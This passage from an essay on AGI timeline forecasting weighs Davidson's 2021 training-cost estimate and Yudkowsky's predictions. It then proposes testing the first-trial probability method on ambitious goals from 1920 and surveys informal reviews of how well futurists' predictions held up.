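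In the central case of Davidson's 2021 report, the most expensive training run of 2036 costs $1 billion. That figure now looks too low, since developers are on course to spend that much within about two years. His calendar-year prior contains no such figure, so critics have nothing to check before 2036. Even then, one result would be weak evidence about whether a forecast of a few per cent was right.

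Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did but gave few dates. He guessed that the exact GPT design of the time, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off at about the ability one might expect of a GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4. This counts against him, but not decisively, because developers have also trained them to reason at length before answering. He also expected a new paradigm to overtake deep learning, and Alexander sees no sign of one. Alexander still thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before the 2050s, since either fast progress in deep learning or a new paradigm would have been enough. That judgment, too, assumes AGI is now close.

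### A test on the predictions of 1920

Testing whether Davidson's method is well calibrated requires applying it to many developments, not just AGI. He proposed listing the developments that people in 1920 thought would be important in the 20th century, then checking how well his method would have performed on them. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Testing the first-trial probability wouldn't require a long list of past goals. Suppose someone found 20 ambitious goals in documents from 1920 and counted how many had been achieved by 2000. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 predicts about four successes, 1/100 predicts nine, and 1/1000 predicts one or two. If 1/300 were right and the goals were independent, the chance of nine or more successes would be only about 1%. The hard part would be choosing goals as ambitious as AGI without being influenced by how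 they turned out.

The nearest substitutes are informal. *Technological predictions*, a blog post about forecasts from 1903 to 1970, concludes that most made before 1950 came true, while most later ones did not, except in communications. Its author calls it a picture book without systematic rigour. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports on predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right. Even simple scoring like this runs into disputes. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than 50 years, and the scorers marked him wrong, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later.
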